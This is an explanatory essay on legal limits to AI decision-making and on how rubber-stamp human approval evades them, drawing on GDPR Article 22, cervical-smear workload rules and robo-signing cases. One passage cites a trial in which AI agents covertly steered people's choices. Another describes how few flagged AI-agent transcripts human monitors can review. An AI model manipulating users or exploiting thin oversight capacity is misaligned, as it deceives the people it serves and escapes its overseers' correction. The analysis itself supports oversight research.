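# Enforcing caps on AI decision-making when human sign-off may be nominal

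## Limits on AI decisions and the ways to check them

A delegation cap is a legal limit on which decisions, or what share of them, an organisation may leave to an AI or other automated system. The European Union first put one into its data protection law in 1995, and the spread of AI into hiring, lending, welfare and medicine has prompted proposals for more. Caps usually exempt any decision that a person has approved, so an organisation can let software decide, have an employee click "approve" without looking at the case, and still comply with the wording of the law. This is nominal sign-off, or rubber-stamping. Meaningful human involvement is review by a person who actually considers the case and has the authority, competence, information and time to change the outcome. The two are hard to tell apart from outside because both leave a human name next to a decision.

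Some reasons for capping delegation are practical. Software that learns from past records can repeat the discrimination in them across thousands of cases, and the people who lose out may never know why. *Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* (Levitina, 2024) gives the example of a British visa-screening tool that treated nationality as a risk factor. The Home Office suspended the tool after accusations of "entrenched racism".

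In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that economies, states and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they could not run without human labour and thought. If AI takes over that work, people lose influence over these institutions even when every AI system does what its operator asked. Competition speeds this up, since firms that keep strict human oversight lose ground to firms that drop it. Kulveit and colleagues include limits on AI autonomy among their remedies, but expect them to be mostly stopgaps because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get round it.

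Limiting AI decisions can mean giving up real benefits. *The social consequences of AI delegation* (2026) points out that AI advice can improve decisions that were poor to begin with and can reach people who could never afford a professional.

### Three forms of cap

A cap can ban certain kinds of solely automated decisions, meaning decisions an organisation takes without meaningful human involvement. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and the provisions that replaced it in the UK take this form.

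A reserved list names particular decisions and requires a human to make them. Existing laws reserve some decisions individually. A 2024 California statute, for example, requires a licensed clinician to make any decision to deny care as medically unnecessary. Longer lists are still proposals. *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs?* (2025) draws on administrative law, which treats some powers as non-delegable, and suggests that humans, or AIs under close human instruction, should set critical risk thresholds and the rules for autonomous weapons. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) proposes that people make the final decision in all high-risk operations, such as robotic surgery. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI developers disclose which go/no-go decisions they reserve for humans, such as those on large training runs and internal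 deployments. Developers would have to publish their lists but would still choose what to put on them.

The remaining form is a numerical share, such as a rule that AI may make no more than half of a company's major decisions. No country appears to have enacted one. Kulveit and colleagues suggest tracking the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make, which such a cap would require, but recent attempts at a similar measurement suggest that this fraction would be hard to define. Pistillo and colleagues collect the figures that Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, published in 2026 about its own research work. Claude did none of the measured work fully autonomously. It "led" 26% of the work, meaning that it completed most of a task from a high-level request while humans supervised and approved the output. In over 90% of the work, it did at least large chunks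 under close human direction. The share of work that Anthropic has delegated is therefore zero, about a quarter or over 90%, depending on the definition. If a cap exempted work that humans approve, the 26% could be left out of the count.

Averages can mislead too. Pistillo and colleagues warn that people may stay marginally involved in most of a company's research while AI leads every task in one line of it. A company could also lower its measured share of AI decisions by counting more of the trivial decisions people make.

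### Article 22 of the GDPR

The GDPR is the EU's main law on personal data. It has applied since 2018, when it replaced a directive of 1995 that already limited solely automated decisions. Article 22, which GDPR.eu's *General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)* reprints, gives people a right not to be subject to certain decisions, and it applies only where three conditions hold together:

- There is a decision about the person. (The EU's Court of Justice has read this broadly enough to take in some credit scores.)
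- The decision rests solely on automated processing, which includes profiling, the automated analysis of personal data to predict something about someone.
- The decision has legal effects for the person or affects them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble mentions the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

Although the text is worded as a right, Levitina describes it as working like a general prohibition, under which the organisation must arrange human review before the decision even if nobody asks for it.

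Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate fully: the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, EU or national law authorises it and lays down safeguards, or the person has given explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention afterwards, give their point of view and contest the result.

Whether Article 22 applies then depends almost entirely on the word "solely". The EU's data protection authorities, which enforce the law in each country, give the official reading in guidelines last revised in February 2018. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, a note from the Spanish authority (AEPD), quotes the central passage, under which a controller (the organisation responsible for the data) cannot escape Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". Oversight must be more than "a token gesture", and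 whoever carries it out needs the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. A decision still counts as solely automated if an employee routinely applies automatic profiles with no actual influence on the result, but not if the employee treats the output as a recommendation and weighs other factors before deciding.

The AEPD turns this into questions an inspector could ask. Does the reviewer have the power to change the outcome? Does the reviewer know the subject well enough to dispute it? Does the employer penalise disagreement, or limit how many decisions a reviewer may dispute? Can the reviewer step in before the decision takes effect, with the necessary information, tools and time? A Dutch appeal court put similar questions to Uber in 2023 over its dismissals of drivers.

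In the EU, the ban on token human involvement appears in guidance, but Britain has since written the idea into statute. Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* records that Articles 22A to 22D have replaced Article 22 in Britain. Under the new text, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Art. 22A GDPR Automated processing and significant decisions*, a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. "Meaningful" is left largely undefined, apart from an instruction to consider how far the decision relied on profiling.

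Article 22 remains in force in the EU, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. *GDPR position Omnibus* (2026), by the digital rights network EDRi, warned that the proposal could make automated decisions the default in employment, credit and access to services, with human intervention reduced to a formality. By March 2026, a draft compromise among member states had dropped the change to Article 22, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. The member states settled their common position on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). The package is not yet law, and White's *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* reported the next day that the European Parliament still had to agree its own position before negotiations could start.

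### How the exemption becomes a way round

Suppose a lender uses software to reject applications and does not want to rely on consent or contract. It can hire a few people to confirm each rejection and declare that humans make the decisions. If regulators accept the declaration, Article 22 no longer applies. On a narrow reading of the law, the lender also no longer has to tell applicants that automated decision-making exists. Levitina argues that this lack of notice helps hide the evasion of Article 22, because people who do not know that software judged them have no reason to complain, and the breach becomes practically impossible to detect.

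In *Humanwashing*, Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) see the same incentive wherever a rule exempts systems in which a human plays a role. Such rules encourage describing a system as having a "human in the loop" without being more specific. They quote the technology policy researcher Ben Green, who argued in 2022 that oversight requirements can make matters worse by letting government agencies adopt flawed algorithms and then avoid accountability for the harm.

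*Behavioural feasible set* (2026) applies an older distinction from economics between formal authority, which is the right to decide, and real authority, which belongs to whoever controls the information. A manager who signs off on options that a system selected and framed may hold only formal authority, even if the organisation did not intend this.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's output even when other available evidence contradicts it. It can make sign-off nominal even when the reviewer has plenty of time and means well. Pistillo and colleagues cite a trial in which people's AI agents were covertly assigned an option to favour, and people chose that option 86% of the time. This is consistent with automation bias, although an agent that argued well could get the same result from people who were paying attention.

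Human review may make some decisions less accurate. Wilson and colleagues cite a survey of more than a hundred studies, by Vaccaro and colleagues, in which humans and AI together did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The losses were in decision tasks, and adding a human lowered performance where the AI was the stronger partner. If these results hold up, a cap on AI decisions in such tasks needs a justification other than accuracy, such as accountability or keeping people in control, and its supporters should expect more errors.

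### The arithmetic of capacity

Whether reviewers had time is the easiest part of the problem to check, because it takes no access to anyone's thoughts. Take an organisation that makes 10,000 decisions a day, each needing 6 minutes of human attention:

10,000 × 6 minutes = 60,000 minutes = 1,000 hours

Suppose an organisation has 10,000 cases a day and proper review takes 6 minutes per case. It needs 1,000 hours of review a day, or about 143 reviewers working 7 hours each. If it employs only ten, they have about 25 seconds per case. Their caseload ratio, the number of cases per reviewer in a given period, is 1,000 a day, where proper review would allow 70.

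The average time per case is the number of reviewers times their working hours, divided by the number of cases. All three figures come from payroll and system records. The AEPD applies the same calculation to a reviewer who must oversee decisions on 100 reports of 100 pages every day, which comes to 21 pages a minute.

The average does not show how long any single case took, because the ten reviewers might skim the obvious ones and study the rest. But they have only 70 hours between them. If they gave 500 hard cases the full 6 minutes each, that would take 50 hours and leave under 8 seconds for each of the other 9,500. The 6-minute figure is the most open to dispute. An organisation will say that its cases are simple, and a regulator needs independent evidence to challenge that, such as how long the work took before the software arrived.

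AI companies already face a steep version of this in monitoring their own systems. Pistillo and colleagues report that automated monitors at Anthropic flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI agent activity a week, of which people review about 50. At that pace an incident that produced 5,000 flags would take 100 weeks to clear. (Staff would presumably hurry in an emergency, though nobody knows by how much.)

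### When evasion pays

Proper review costs money, so an organisation that cares only about money will compare the cost with the risk of getting caught. The economics of crime, in the form that Gary Becker gave it in 1968, supplies the condition. Evasion pays when

S > p × F

where S is the value of the labour saved, p the probability of detection and F the penalty.

In the example above, using ten reviewers instead of 143 saves about 930 hours a day. At an assumed €30 an hour and 250 working days, S is about €7 million a year. If a regulator has a 5% chance of catching the practice in that year, the penalty must exceed €140 million to deter it, compared with €14 million if the chance is 50%. The GDPR allows fines for breaches of Article 22 of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For a firm whose ceiling is €20 million, even the maximum fine deters only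 if the chance of detection is above 35%.

The condition is crude because it leaves out damage to reputation, compensation claims and managers who obey the law on principle. S also depends on what the organisation would otherwise have done. If a lawful exception applied, the organisation could automate openly and review only the decisions that people contest. If people contested 5% of decisions, reviewing those 500 cases would take 50 hours a day, or about eight reviewers, which costs less than employing ten to pretend to review everything. Organisations are most tempted to use sham review when no exception applies, or when they would rather people did not know that the decisions are automated.

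Legislators can raise F by amending a statute. Raising p takes evidence about what reviewers actually do, and regulators have several kinds to draw on:

- Workload limits set the most cases one reviewer may handle in a period, so that a simple count exposes a breach.
- Seconds per case, which timestamps reveal, show whether anyone could have read what they approved.
- The overrule rate is the share of automated recommendations that human reviewers change; a rate near zero is suspicious, though a very accurate system would produce one too.
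- Written reasons can show that a reviewer engaged with the facts of a case, unless software wrote those as well.
- Self-reporting is an organisation's own account, to a regulator or the public, of what it automates.
- Supervisory examination is a regulator's inspection of files, systems and staff to test that account.
- Logs record what the system recommended and what the reviewer then did, and so bear on the separate duty of human oversight in the EU's AI Act.
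- Planted errors are known mistakes that a tester slips in among real cases to measure how often reviewers catch them, much as researchers do in experiments on reviewers.

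## A legal workload limit for people who read cervical smears

Since 1992, American law has capped the caseload ratio for reading Pap smears, which are microscope slides of cervical cells examined for signs of cancer or the changes that precede it. Cytotechnologists, laboratory staff trained to examine cells, do most of the reading. Most slides are normal, so a reader who skims them and reports "negative" will usually be right, and the mistakes may not surface for years.

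In November 1987 the *Wall Street Journal* reported on laboratories that were missing cancers through careless reading. *The Pap Test*, a television programme that the College of American Pathologists funded soon afterwards, described the business behind it. Some laboratories sold smear tests to doctors for as little as $1.50 to win their more profitable orders, and kept the price down by making readers go faster. Workloads could reach 150 to 200 slides a day, or about two minutes a slide. Witnesses at a Senate hearing in January 1988 said that as many as 20% to 40% of results were inaccurate and blamed "pap mills", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate Panel Backs Stricter Medical Lab Rules* (1988). (The programme attributed about half of the errors to doctors who took poor samples, which no limit on readers could fix.)

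The press coverage helped lead to the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, according to CDC's *Regulatory Closure of Cervical Cytology Laboratories*. The detailed regulations took effect in September 1992.

### The rule

The workload rule is section 493.1274 of title 42 of the federal regulations, which the government publishes online in the eCFR. It has five main parts:

- No reader may examine more than 100 slides in 24 hours, counting work at every laboratory.
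- A reader must spread those 100 slides over at least an eight-hour workday, which allows 4.8 minutes each. Someone who examines slides for fewer hours gets proportionately fewer.
- The laboratory's technical supervisor sets a personal limit for each reader, based on checks of that reader's accuracy, and reassesses it at least every six months.
- The laboratory keeps records of how many slides each reader examined and for how many hours. Readers supply these figures themselves, including for other employers, under a separate section of the Code of Federal Regulations' *Standard; Cytotechnologist responsibilities*.
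- A second qualified person re-examines at least 10% of the cases that cytotechnologists called negative, before the laboratory reports the results. The selection is random but has to include some high-risk patients.

Abnormal slides go to the technical supervisor for confirmation. When a patient has a serious lesion, the laboratory must also recheck any negative smears it still holds from her for the previous five years.

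The ceiling of 100 came from expert consensus rather than an experiment, according to *Cytology Workload Issues* (Gutierrez, 2016), a presentation by an official of the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices.

### Counting slides that a machine has screened first

Since 2003 many laboratories have used machines that scan each slide and direct the reader to the most suspicious areas, called fields of view. One widely used device, the ThinPrep Imaging System, picks 22 fields, and its competitor FocalPoint picks 10. If the reader finds nothing abnormal in those fields, they can report the slide as negative. Otherwise they must examine the whole slide, which is called a full manual review.

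The FDA at first allowed 200 slides a day on ThinPrep and 170 on FocalPoint, as CAP Today's *Cytology screening limits, by the numbers* reports. Laboratories counted their slides in inconsistent ways, so in 2010 the FDA published a common method. Gagnon (2012) writes it as a formula:

0.5 × (fields only) + 1 × (full review only) + 1.5 × (fields, then full review) ≤ 100

The weights stand for 2.4, 4.8 and 7.2 minutes of work.

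Take a reader who examines slides for six hours and spends the other two hours of her shift on other duties. Her ceiling is 100 × 6/8 = 75. She checks the selected fields on 100 slides, and 20 of them need a full review:

(80 × 0.5) + (20 × 1.5) = 40 + 30 = 70

She may read five more slides entirely by eye, and then she has to stop. She will have handled 105 slides in 360 minutes, about 3.4 minutes each. If her supervisor had set her personal limit at 80 slides for a full day, she would have been allowed only 60 in six hours and would already be in breach.

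The weights also affect how a reader behaves. A full review uses three times as much of the day's allowance as a quick negative. This is fair if the employer judges readers by the weighted count, which credits the extra work, but if the employer counts raw slides, every full review makes the reader look slow.

### What happened when readers sped up

Elsheikh, Kirkpatrick and colleagues (2010), in *Increasing Cytotechnologist Workload Above 100 Slides Per Day*, tested the effect of pace at a laboratory in Indiana. Three cytotechnologists read 9,667 smears over eight weeks with the ThinPrep device. They worked first at their usual speed, then as fast as they felt was safe, and finally with a target about 15% above that. Other staff reread every slide.

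| | Usual pace | Fastest phase |
|---|---|---|
| Slides per day | 87.8 | 118.5 |
| Minutes per slide | 5.0 | 3.7 |
| Slides given a full manual review | 25.2% | 20.1% |
| Slides reported abnormal | 10.4% | 8.3% |
| Abnormal slides missed | 3.8% | 7.0% |

The rise in missed slides, from 11 to 21, was just short of statistical significance by the usual test. Elsheikh and colleagues report the fall in abnormal findings as highly significant, but their tables are inconsistent. The three readers' results for the fastest phase add up to 267 abnormal slides, while the combined table lists 300. If 300 is correct, the rate was 9.7% of the 3,107 slides read in that phase, and a fall that small could easily be chance.

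Levi and colleagues repeated the design with three readers on the FocalPoint device, and Elsheikh (2012) summarises the results in *Productivity and Quality Assurance in the Era of Automated Screening Task Force*. As the pace rose from 77 to 114 slides a day, full reviews fell from 38% of slides to 19%, and abnormal findings fell from 15.5% to 10.5%. The two studies had only six readers between them, and neither had a comparison group that kept to its normal pace. Still, in both studies, readers saved time by fully reviewing fewer slides.

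The law would have allowed most of this work. The fastest phase in Indiana came to about 83 slides a day by the weighted count, which is under the full-day ceiling of 100 and roughly the limit for 6.7 hours of actual screening. Accuracy apparently fell even when people screened at a pace the regulation allows.

### Pressure for lower limits, and for a higher one

In 2011 a task force of the American Society of Cytopathology, chaired by Elsheikh, recommended an average of no more than 70 weighted slides a day and no more than seven hours of screening. The readers in the two studies had been doing about 66 and 67 weighted slides a day at their usual pace, so the recommended limit is close to their normal workload. The task force also recommended full manual review of at least 15% of slides, or twice the laboratory's rate of abnormal findings if that was higher. This minimum limits the shortcut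 that readers took in both studies.

Elsheikh's main complaint about the official device limits was that manufacturers had extrapolated them from partial workdays. One reader in the ThinPrep trial averaged "230 slides a day" while working 4.2 hours. At 200 slides in eight hours, handling and computer work would leave 53 seconds per slide to look at 22 fields, or 2.4 seconds per field.

The federal ceiling has stayed at 100 slides. New York's has been stricter, at 80 gynaecological slides, or up to 96 for experienced and accurate readers with the laboratory director's approval. In August 2026 the state proposed raising the standard limit to 100 (New York State Department of Health, *Specialty Requirements by Category*, 2026). The standard covers readers who use semi-automated devices, so the proposal would loosen a caseload limit for machine-assisted review.

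### Inspection and its blind spot

Inspectors visit cytology laboratories at least every two years. If they find problems, federal regulators can send in outside cytotechnologists to reread a sample of at least 100 specimens. Penalties range from a supervised plan of correction to fines, loss of Medicare payments and closure. Regulators closed ten laboratories between 1992 and 1994, fewer than 1% of the total, according to the CDC. The CDC does not separate overwork from other failings, so the closures are evidence that the threat of sanctions was real, but not that the workload limit identified the worst laboratories.

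Breaches of the paperwork duties are easy to prove. In 2024 inspectors were still citing laboratories for having no procedures to set personal limits, prorate them or record hours.

Checking accuracy is much harder. The CDC gives the example of a laboratory that finds 20 abnormal slides among 1,000. Rereading the other 980 turns up five more. If the second reader catches everything, the laboratory missed 5 of 25, or 20%, which is about the rate at which the CDC would investigate. But *Surrogate indicators of sensitivity in gynecologic cytology* cites evidence that rereading catches only about 30% of missed slides at the mildest grade of abnormality, and none at higher grades. If the rereading in the CDC's example caught 30%, the laboratory would have missed about 17 slides, and its true miss rate would be 45%. Using this method, most American laboratories report that they find well over 95%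 of abnormal smears, while large blinded studies put the figure at around 80%.

A law that relied on one employee to spot-check another's approvals of AI outputs could run into the same problem, because the second reviewer would also know that nearly every case had already passed.

### Ceilings as targets, and time without attention

The regulation states that the 100-slide maximum "must not be employed as an individual's performance target", and a study by Elsheikh and colleagues supports that caution. The researchers told their three readers that the higher numbers were expectations, not a quota, but the readers set themselves quotas anyway. Two used timers to keep pace. In interviews afterwards, they said they had ignored subtle warning signs, stopped discussing difficult slides with colleagues and thought less about patients.

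Even a court treated the legal maximum as the normal pace. In 1995 a federal judge ruled that tests of readers' competence had to match normal working conditions as far as practicable. In *CLIA Program; Cytology Proficiency Testing* (Federal Register, 1995), the health department responded by proposing to run the tests at that maximum, 12.5 slides an hour. But it objected that it had never meant the maximum as a target, and appealed.

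But laboratories do not always work up to the legal limit. Elsheikh reports a 2010 survey of 31 laboratories in which every hospital laboratory averaged under 100 machine-assisted slides a day and none of the others exceeded 140, although the devices' approved limits were 170 and 200. The large commercial laboratories, where pressure was probably greatest, barely took part. Pay and competition seem to matter at least as much as the legal limit, so a ban on paying by the slide might do more than a slightly lower limit.

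The other objection, that time spent does not prove attention, is harder to answer. The limit gives readers enough time but does not make them use it. In the Indiana study's fastest phase, readers rushed even though they had time to spare, and they ran out of slides before their shifts ended. A daily total also does not show how a reader divided the time between slides. Timestamps would show this, but a reviewer can leave a file open without reading it.

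A workload limit is much more useful for proving that review was bad than that it was good. Counting is enough to establish a breach, which is an advantage over a law that only requires review to be "meaningful". But an organisation that stays under the limit has shown only that proper review was possible.

### Carrying the limit over to AI decisions

The regulation counts one patient's specimen on one slide as a unit. An AI law would need an equally firm unit, such as one decision about one person. Otherwise, an employer could count fifty people as a single "case".

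Difficulty is a bigger problem, and it already arises with slides. The health department explained in 1995 that 12.5 slides an hour assumes that about 5% are abnormal. For competence tests, in which up to 80% may be abnormal, it allowed only five an hour. If n is the time for a normal slide and a the time for an abnormal one, in minutes, the two rates give:

0.95n + 0.05a = 4.8

0.20n + 0.80a = 12

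This works out at about 4.3 minutes for a normal slide and 14 for an abnormal one. The second figure is probably too high, because the department also wanted to allow for unfamiliar stains and report forms.

If software clears the easy cases and half of those that reach a human are difficult, the average review time rises to about 9 minutes, and the number of cases a reviewer can properly handle in eight hours falls from 100 to about 53. An organisation that kept its old ratio of cases to reviewers would give them roughly half the time they need, while reporting that caseloads had not changed.

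The obvious remedy is to weight the count, giving more credit for cases with conflicting evidence or long files. People would then argue over the weights. Gutierrez proposed in 2016 that the imaging device should calculate each reader's weights from their recent speed. On its own, this would reward rushing, since a reader who hurried for a few weeks would earn lower weights and a larger allowance. Gutierrez suggested keeping the weights within a range taken from a CDC study that timed 102 readers. For AI decisions, a regulator could run a similar study with experienced reviewers under no time pressure, and repeat it whenever the software changes the mix of cases.

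Many AI decisions also have no later test, like a biopsy, to show whether they were right. A laboratory eventually learns about some of its mistakes because patients fall ill, and it can then adjust a reader's personal limit. A lender rarely finds out whether a rejected applicant would have repaid. In such fields a regulator would have to set caseloads with little evidence of how accuracy changes with speed, unless it measured this by planting errors. The health department rejected that approach for smears in 1995 because it thought staff would recognise the test slides immediately. Planted errors should be easier to disguise in digital files.

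Smear reading itself is moving to AI. The FDA-cleared Genius Digital Diagnostics System shows the reader a gallery of cells from each slide. *Enhancing efficiency and improving turnaround time* presents such tools as an answer to staff shortages. Under the manual for the system's review station, from the manufacturer Hologic, the laboratory's technical supervisor sets individual workload limits. A supervisor knows the readers and the cases better than a legislator does, but also works for the organisation that gains from a higher limit.

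## Foreclosure papers and debt lawsuits signed in seconds

American law set no caseload limit for the people who signed foreclosure papers. In many states a lender has to go to court to take a borrower's home, and its main evidence is an affidavit, a sworn statement of who owns the loan and how much the borrower owes. The signer swears to know the facts personally or to have checked the company's records, and the judge can then order the foreclosure without hearing a witness. Defaults rose sharply after 2007, and mortgage servicers, the companies that collect payments and handle foreclosures for the loan's owner, kept up by having a few employees sign thousands of documents a month, largely unread. This became known as robo-signing.

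### What the signers admitted

The best-known signer was Jeffrey Stephan, who ran a team of 14 at GMAC Mortgage. In June 2010 Thomas Cox, a lawyer defending a homeowner in Maine, questioned him under oath. According to the transcript, *Oral deposition of Jeffrey D. Stephan* (2010), Stephan signed 6,000 to 8,000 documents a month, about 400 a day. Outside lawyers had filled in the figures, and his staff did not verify them. Stephan compared the amounts with the company's computer system "in general terms". He did not read the other paragraphs, check that the exhibits were attached, or appear before the notary who certified his signature. He agreed that, apart from the balances and the due date, he did not know whether anything in the affidavits was true.

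Stephan kept no log of what he signed. When Cox asked how long an affidavit took, he said five to ten minutes, which his own volume contradicts:

400 × 5 minutes = 2,000 minutes = 33 hours a day

In an eight-hour day, he had 72 seconds for each of the 400 documents. Some were deeds and other papers that he may have signed faster. But for his estimate to hold, fewer than a quarter could have been affidavits, even if the rest took no time.

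ProPublica's *Read the Depositions That Sparked the Foreclosure Scandal* collects similar testimony from other companies. Erica Johnson-Seck of OneWest Bank spent "not more than 30 seconds" on each document. Beth Ann Cottrell of Chase said she lacked personal knowledge of what she signed but had "personal knowledge that my staff has personal knowledge". A Wells Fargo employee checked only the dates.

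These practices came to light because a few borrowers fought their cases and their lawyers questioned the signers. Stephan had testified in Florida in December 2009 that his staff did not verify the information, but the scandal broke only after the later Maine deposition. Most borrowers had no lawyer or had one who never questioned a signer.

### What examiners could and could not see in the files

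In late 2010 federal bank regulators inspected 14 servicers that handled more than two-thirds of the country's mortgages. They read about 2,800 foreclosure files, interviewed staff and reviewed the companies' self-assessments. *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (Federal Reserve, OCC and OTS, 2011) confirmed that signers often had not checked what they swore to. Most servicers had too few staff to review documents properly, and most had no clear trail from the figures in an affidavit to their own records.

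The finding about signers came mainly from the interviews and self-assessments. The files looked much better. The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, and the servicers generally had the right to foreclose. Where the amounts were wrong, the difference was typically under $500, and it went against the borrower in nearly half of those cases. A small number of foreclosures should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had just filed for bankruptcy or was already in a trial period for easier loan terms.

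Banks took this as a defence. "We're not evicting people who deserve to stay in their house," said Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan Chase, as quoted by ProPublica. The review only partly supports him. Examiners picked many files because of complaints or on their own judgment, so the sample cannot give a reliable error rate. They also did not trace each loan's full payment history, which might have shown that a servicer's mistake caused the default. Even if Dimon was right about nearly every case, the affidavits were false, because the signers swore to checks they had not made. As with smears, most cases would have come out the same way whether or not anyone looked, so a low error rate is poor evidence that the signers checked.

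In April 2011 the regulators issued orders against all 14 servicers. The order on JPMorgan's bank, which JPMorgan Chase's *Form 8-K* (2011) reproduces, shows what they wanted changed. The bank had to create "a clear and auditable trail" for every fact in an affidavit. It had to review staff workloads within 90 days and then twice a year, and to stop paying outside firms solely for volume or speed. It also had to hire an independent consultant to re-examine foreclosures from 2009 and 2010. The order left the bank to propose its own staffing measures, and did not say how many affidavits one person could sign. (The bank neither admitted nor denied the findings.)

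### How the settlement monitor tested samples

The five largest servicers then settled with the federal government and every state except Oklahoma (Congressional Research Service, *Oversight and Legal Enforcement of the National Mortgage Settlement*). A federal court approved the $25 billion National Mortgage Settlement in April 2012. It set 304 rules for servicers, and an independent monitor, Joseph A. Smith Jr., used 29 tests, called metrics, to check compliance (Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight, 2013).

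Several of the rules dealt with sign-off directly. They required servicers to give employees "reasonable time to prepare, verify, and execute" affidavits, and they banned signature stamps and volume-based payments that encouraged haste. The payment ban would not have affected Stephan, who testified that none of his pay depended on how many documents he signed.

Each bank set up an internal review group, separate from its mortgage business, to run the tests. Smith (2014), in *Monitor's Report Regarding Compliance by Defendant Bank of America, N.A.*, gives the sampling rule: 95% confidence, an expected error rate of 5% and a margin of error of 2 percentage points. The standard formula turns these into a sample size for a large population of loans:

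n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.02² ≈ 456

On most metrics, a bank failed if more than 5% of the sampled loans contained errors, which means 23 or more in a sample of 456. The limit was 1% for the most serious mistakes, such as wrongly selling a home. Because of chance in sampling, a bank with a true error rate of 6% would pass a test with the 5% limit about one time in six.

*Testing a Metric* (2014), from the Office of Mortgage Settlement Oversight, describes how outside accountants then retested part of the sample. A bank that failed had to write a corrective plan, carry it out and take the test again. If the error was widespread, the bank also had to compensate the borrowers it had harmed. It faced a court penalty only if it failed again. The penalty was up to $1 million, or up to $5 million for repeated and widespread failure on the most important metrics, including the one for affidavits.

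The affidavit metric had two parts. The first compared the amounts in each sampled affidavit with the bank's records and counted an error only if the affidavit overstated the debt by more than $99 or 1% of the total, whichever was greater. On a debt of $200,000, the bank could claim up to $2,000 too much and still pass. Most of the discrepancies examiners had found in 2010 would have been too small to count. The second part was a yes-or-no judgment, with no threshold, about whether the sample as a whole pointed to "systemic issues" with signers who lacked personal knowledge. A separate metric checked once a year whether the bank had written policies to make sure signers read what they signed.

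The metrics tested whether the affidavits were accurate, so an affidavit with correct figures passed even if the signer had never looked at them. No metric measured how long signing took. Bank of America passed every metric that its reviewers tested in the second half of 2013, including both affidavit metrics. Across all the banks, failures fell from seven in the first half of 2013 (National Mortgage Professional, *Servicers Still Not Living Up to Monitor's Mandates*, 2013) to one in the second half of 2014 (National Mortgage Professional, *Nationwide Settlement Monitor*, 2015). The banks' records probably improved, since outsiders checked the results, but it is less certain that the signers had begun to read what they signed.

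The journalist David Dayen (2013) pointed out in *Mortgage Settlement Monitor Lets Servicers Steal from Customers for Two Years* that testing under four additional metrics would not begin until April 2014, two years into a settlement that lasted three and a half. He also thought it absurd to tolerate errors in 5% of cases. Some tolerance is hard to avoid in a sampling test, but 5% is a generous threshold for sworn statements that can lead to people losing their homes, even if it suits late paperwork.

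### The lawyer's signature on a debt claim

Courts had dealt with unread approvals in debt collection since the 1990s. The Fair Debt Collection Practices Act of 1977 bans collectors from falsely implying that a message comes from a lawyer. In *Clomon v. Jackson* (1993), a federal appeals court applied this ban to a lawyer who let a collection agency send computer-generated letters with a copy of his signature. He had approved the standard text but not reviewed the debtors' files. The court held the letters misleading because a lawyer's signature implies that the lawyer has formed a view about that particular debt. Courts call the resulting requirement "meaningful attorney involvement."

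The doctrine forbids pretending that a review took place, but does not require one. A later decision of the same court allowed a law firm to send unreviewed letters if they stated clearly that no lawyer had looked at the account. Disclaiming review is harder in a lawsuit, because a lawyer who signs a complaint (the document that opens a case) normally vouches to the court for its contents.

*Bock v. Pressler & Pressler* tested how much review a lawsuit needs. Pressler, a New Jersey law firm, sued Daniel Bock in 2011 over a credit card debt. Software and staff without law degrees checked the client's data, filled in a standard complaint and placed it in an electronic queue. A lawyer, Ralph Gulko, then approved it. Bock settled the debt case and sued the firm. *Bock v. Pressler & Pressler LLP* (2017) recounts that the firm's computer records showed Gulko had the file open for four seconds.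 He reviewed 672 complaints that day, according to Banking and Finance Law Daily (2015).

The district court ruled for Bock in 2014. The judge did not object to the automation and accepted that people could disagree about how much review was reasonable. But "whatever reasonable attorney review may be, a four-second scan is not it", he wrote in *Daniel Bock, Jr. v. Pressler and Pressler, LLP*. When the firm appealed, two federal agencies backed Bock. According to Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *CFPB and FTC File Joint Amicus Brief in FDCPA Case* (2015), they argued that a complaint conveys that a lawyer is "reasonably knowledgeable" about its contents, and that four seconds fails "any conceivable standard".

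The appeals court did not rule on that argument. In 2016 the Supreme Court had tightened the rule that people who sue in federal court must have suffered a concrete harm, so the appeals judges sent the case back for the district court to decide whether Bock had. That court found in May 2017 that he had, and ruled for him again. The case therefore produced no appellate ruling on the four-second review that would bind other courts.

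### How a timestamp became proof

Stephan's case and Gulko's differ in the kind of evidence available. Gulko's caseload alone shows only that he averaged at most 43 seconds per complaint in an eight-hour day:

8 hours × 3,600 seconds / 672 complaints = 43 seconds

That average allows for the possibility that someone read Bock's complaint carefully, but the record of Bock's own file ruled it out. The firm would have had difficulty disputing that record, because its own software had created it automatically, before anyone had a reason to slant it. By contrast, the 1.2 seconds per denial at the health insurer Cigna is an average.

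A timestamp shows how long a file was open, which is an upper limit on review time only if the reviewer did not read the material elsewhere, such as on paper. Four seconds is also an easy case. In 2018, insideARM, a trade publication for debt collectors, asked in *Debt Collection Law Firm Files Findings of Fact, Conclusions of Law* whether a meaningful review takes 30 seconds, five minutes or two hours, and noted that there was no formal definition. If a firm gives each complaint two minutes, neither the firm nor a regulator can tell from *Bock* whether that is legally safe.

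Someone also has to obtain the record. Bock had a lawyer and sued, but people who do not answer a debt claim usually lose by default judgment, and nobody then asks to see the firm's computer logs.

### The Bureau's cases against two law firms

A public agency can demand records without waiting for a debtor to contest a lawsuit. In 2014 the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) sued Frederick J. Hanna & Associates, a Georgia law firm that it described as operating "less like a law firm than a factory" (CFPB's *Complaint* (2014)). According to JD Supra's *CFPB Settles with Debt Collection Mill*, the CFPB alleged that the firm filed over 350,000 suits between 2009 and 2013 with only eight to 16 lawyers, who rarely spent more than a minute on each. One lawyer signed about 138,000 suits in two years, according to insideARM's *CFPB Sues Debt Collection Law Firm*.

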